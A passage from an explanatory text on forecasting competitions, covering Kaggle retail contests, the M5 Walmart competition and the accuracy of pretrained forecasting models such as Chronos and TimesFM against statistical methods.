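The six contests that Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed ran between 2014 and 2018 on Kaggle, a platform where companies supply data and offer prizes. They all used daily or weekly data and included some of the outside information that M4 withheld. The table gives the errors of the winner and the 50th-placed entry as a share of the error of the better of two naive forecasts, one repeating the last value and the other repeating the last value from the same season. Each contest used its own error measure, so the figures are not comparable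 between rows.

| Contest | Winning approach | Winner | 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, weekly department sales (2014) | Mostly exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart, daily sales around storms (2015) | Smooth baseline plus a shared regression | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann, daily store sales (2015) | Boosted trees | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Wikipedia, daily page views (2017) | Neural networks | 0.73 | 0.82 |
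| Favorita, daily product sales (2018) | Boosted trees and neural networks | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit, daily restaurant visitors (2018) | Boosted trees and neural networks | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Component methods won the first contest. For each department, the winner extracted the sales patterns that the stores had in common, discarded the rest as noise, and then forecast with ordinary local methods. One of these, exponential smoothing after a seasonal decomposition, would have won by itself. The second-placed team included a structural model in its combination, but how much that model contributed is unknown. Everyone in the top eight shifted the data so that holidays fell in the same week each year. The third-placed entry averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for growth and warm days, and was only 4 per cent worse than the winner.

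From the Rossmann contest onwards, boosted trees and neural networks trained on many series became the dominant methods. FFORMA uses boosted trees to choose weights, but in these contests the trees forecast sales directly. Each day in each store becomes one row of a table, with columns for recent average sales, the day of the week, promotions and the number of days until the next holiday. The trees learn which combinations of these lead to high or low sales.

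Trees, unlike trend components, can't continue a trend beyond the range of outcomes in their training data, because their forecasts are averages of those outcomes. If a store's sales have risen steadily from 100 to 120, a tree can't forecast 125. The Rossmann winner therefore adjusted the forecasts with a separate regression for the trend, which in effect put a trend component back.

State-space methods remained competitive in some contests. In the Wikipedia contest, which had about 145,000 series, the eighth-placed entrant used Kalman filters for the more predictable pages and medians of recent views for the rest. Its forecasts were about 6 per cent worse than those of the winning neural networks. In the Rossmann contest, the best entry built on ARIMA and exponential smoothing came 26th, 11 per cent behind the winner, even though it also used boosted trees to forecast what the time series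 models missed.

The value of outside information varied. Holidays and promotions were essential in the Rossmann contest. Fuel prices and unemployment did not help forecast Walmart's department sales, and weather data added little even in the contest about storms. The lack of outside information therefore reduced M4 entrants' accuracy most on series affected by promotions and holidays, which are known in advance.

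The shift towards machine learning may partly reflect better software and contestants copying earlier winners. Many entrants in the top 25 never described their methods. Bojer and Meldgaard say the gap between 1st and 25th place in the Favorita, restaurant and storm contests was small enough to be due to chance.

### M5: Walmart's daily sales

Makridakis and his colleagues ran M5 on Kaggle in 2020. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes the data as the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores over more than five years. Entrants had to forecast the next 28 days, and this time they had dates, prices, holidays and other events. The 30,490 combinations of product and store, together with their totals for departments, stores and states, make 42,840 series at twelve levels.

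M5 also changed the error measure. Suppose a product sells nothing on six days out of ten and one unit on each of the other four. The median is zero, so a forecast of zero minimises the absolute error, but a shop that relied on it would never restock. M5 used squared errors, which are minimised by the mean, 0.4. It also weighted each series by its revenue. Total revenue is the same at each of the 12 levels of aggregation, so each level counts for a twelfth of the score, and the single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product series together.

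The winner averaged forecasts from several sets of boosted trees, trained across series with the program LightGBM. The best benchmark chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and summed the forecasts to get totals. The winner's error was about 22 per cent lower on the official score, but *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) quotes a gap of only about 3 per cent for individual products in individual stores.

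Kolassa (2021) reports in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that only 7.5 per cent of the M5 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. The winner had a smaller squared error than exponential smoothing on 58.5 per cent of series, and exponential smoothing beat all five leading entries on 19.3 per cent. Kolassa concedes that some teams may have lost interest after a first attempt, so the 7.5 per cent may understate what a determined team could achieve.

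M5 also scored a single 28-day period. *Wielding Occam's razor* tested methods on Walmart data over 13 non-overlapping periods. Exponential smoothing was 0.57 per cent more accurate than a combination of LightGBM models and required much less computation. The combination was not the one that won M5, so the test does not overturn the M5 result, but it suggests that the two approaches are close to equally accurate on this kind of data.

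Walmart may be an unusually favourable case for exponential smoothing. Kolassa notes that it keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, whereas most retailers rely on them. A promotion can multiply sales for a week, and a method that uses only past sales will miss the increase. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021), however, finds that the M5 series differ little from those of two other grocery retailers. Both can be right if sales series have similar trends and seasonal patterns but respond to promotions very differently.

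A separate M5 contest asked for the range of possible sales instead of a single number. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes an entry that used an innovations state-space model (ISSM), the form with a single source of error. The entry came sixth of 909, with a score of 0.162 against the winner's 0.154. The paper also reports that it had the best result of any entry for individual products in individual stores, and beat the ETS and ARIMA benchmarks at every level. This is evidence that state-space models can cope with sparse daily sales, which M4 left out entirely, provided that someone adapts them to the data.

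Small gains in accuracy may not change what a shop orders, because many products are sold to stores only in packs. Kolassa found that stores at a European retailer could order only 168 of 929 products singly, and the most common pack size was twelve. If a shop has no stock and must order in packs of eight, forecasts of four and six units lead to the same order.

The 2024 VN1 contest had a similar pattern. LightGBM and combinations did well, but surprisingly few participants beat the naive forecast, according to the International Institute of Forecasters.

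### Pretrained forecasting models

Since about 2023, technology companies have built forecasting models that work somewhat like language models. The developer trains one large neural network on a huge collection of series from many fields. A user gives it the history of a new series, and it returns forecasts without estimating any parameters for that series. This is an extreme form of global method. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are well-known examples.

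The first version of Chronos, from 2024, is one example. It divides the series by its average absolute value, so 90, 100 and 110 become 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. It then rounds each number to one of several thousand fixed values, which it treats as words. The network estimates the probability of each possible next value, draws one at random, adds it to the end of the series and repeats. Many such runs give a range of possible futures. The model has no explicit level, trend or seasonal component, so it has to recognise these patterns from the history.

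The M4 outcomes have been public since July 2018, so a network may have been trained on the series it is later tested on. Google included M4 in the training data for the first TimesFM. Amazon trained the first Chronos on the monthly, weekly, daily and hourly M4 series, but kept the yearly and quarterly ones for testing. Removing the M4 files from the training data may not prevent this overlap, because the same economic statistics can appear in other public collections, often with later years added.

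In 2024 Nixtla, which sells a competing model, tested Amazon's Chronos on more than 50,000 series absent from its training data. Most were yearly and quarterly M4 series, and the rest came from M1, M3 and tourism. Nixtla compared Chronos with a combination of ETS, ARIMA, complex exponential smoothing and the dynamic optimised Theta model, the four methods behind the sixth-placed M4 entry. The combination was about 10 per cent more accurate. Amazon's researchers replied with a comparison on a much wider range of datasets, where Chronos was about as accurate as the combination and faster on average. Each company had an interest in its result, but the two findings are compatible. Short yearly and quarterly series give a large network little history, and simple statistical combinations did well on them in M4.

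The models have improved since then. Salesforce's GIFT-Eval benchmark, published in late 2024, covers 23 datasets, including M4 at all six frequencies. It comes with a training collection that excludes the test data, and its public ranking marks models whose training data overlapped with the test data. By late 2025, the scaled errors of leading models such as TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 were about 30 per cent below those of the seasonal naive forecast. Automatic ETS, ARIMA and Theta did little or no better than that forecast.

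That is a large gap, but M4 has little influence on it. M4 supplies about 100,000 of the benchmark's 144,000 series but only six of its 97 tests, and the overall score is a geometric mean that weights every test equally. If a model's errors rose by 10 per cent on all six M4 tests, its overall score would worsen by 0.6 per cent. Many of the other tests use long records of quantities such as electricity use and traffic, measured every hour or every few minutes. A forecaster with thirty yearly observations should therefore look at the yearly M4 scores separately, and compare them with the scores of a combination of statistical methods instead of a single one.
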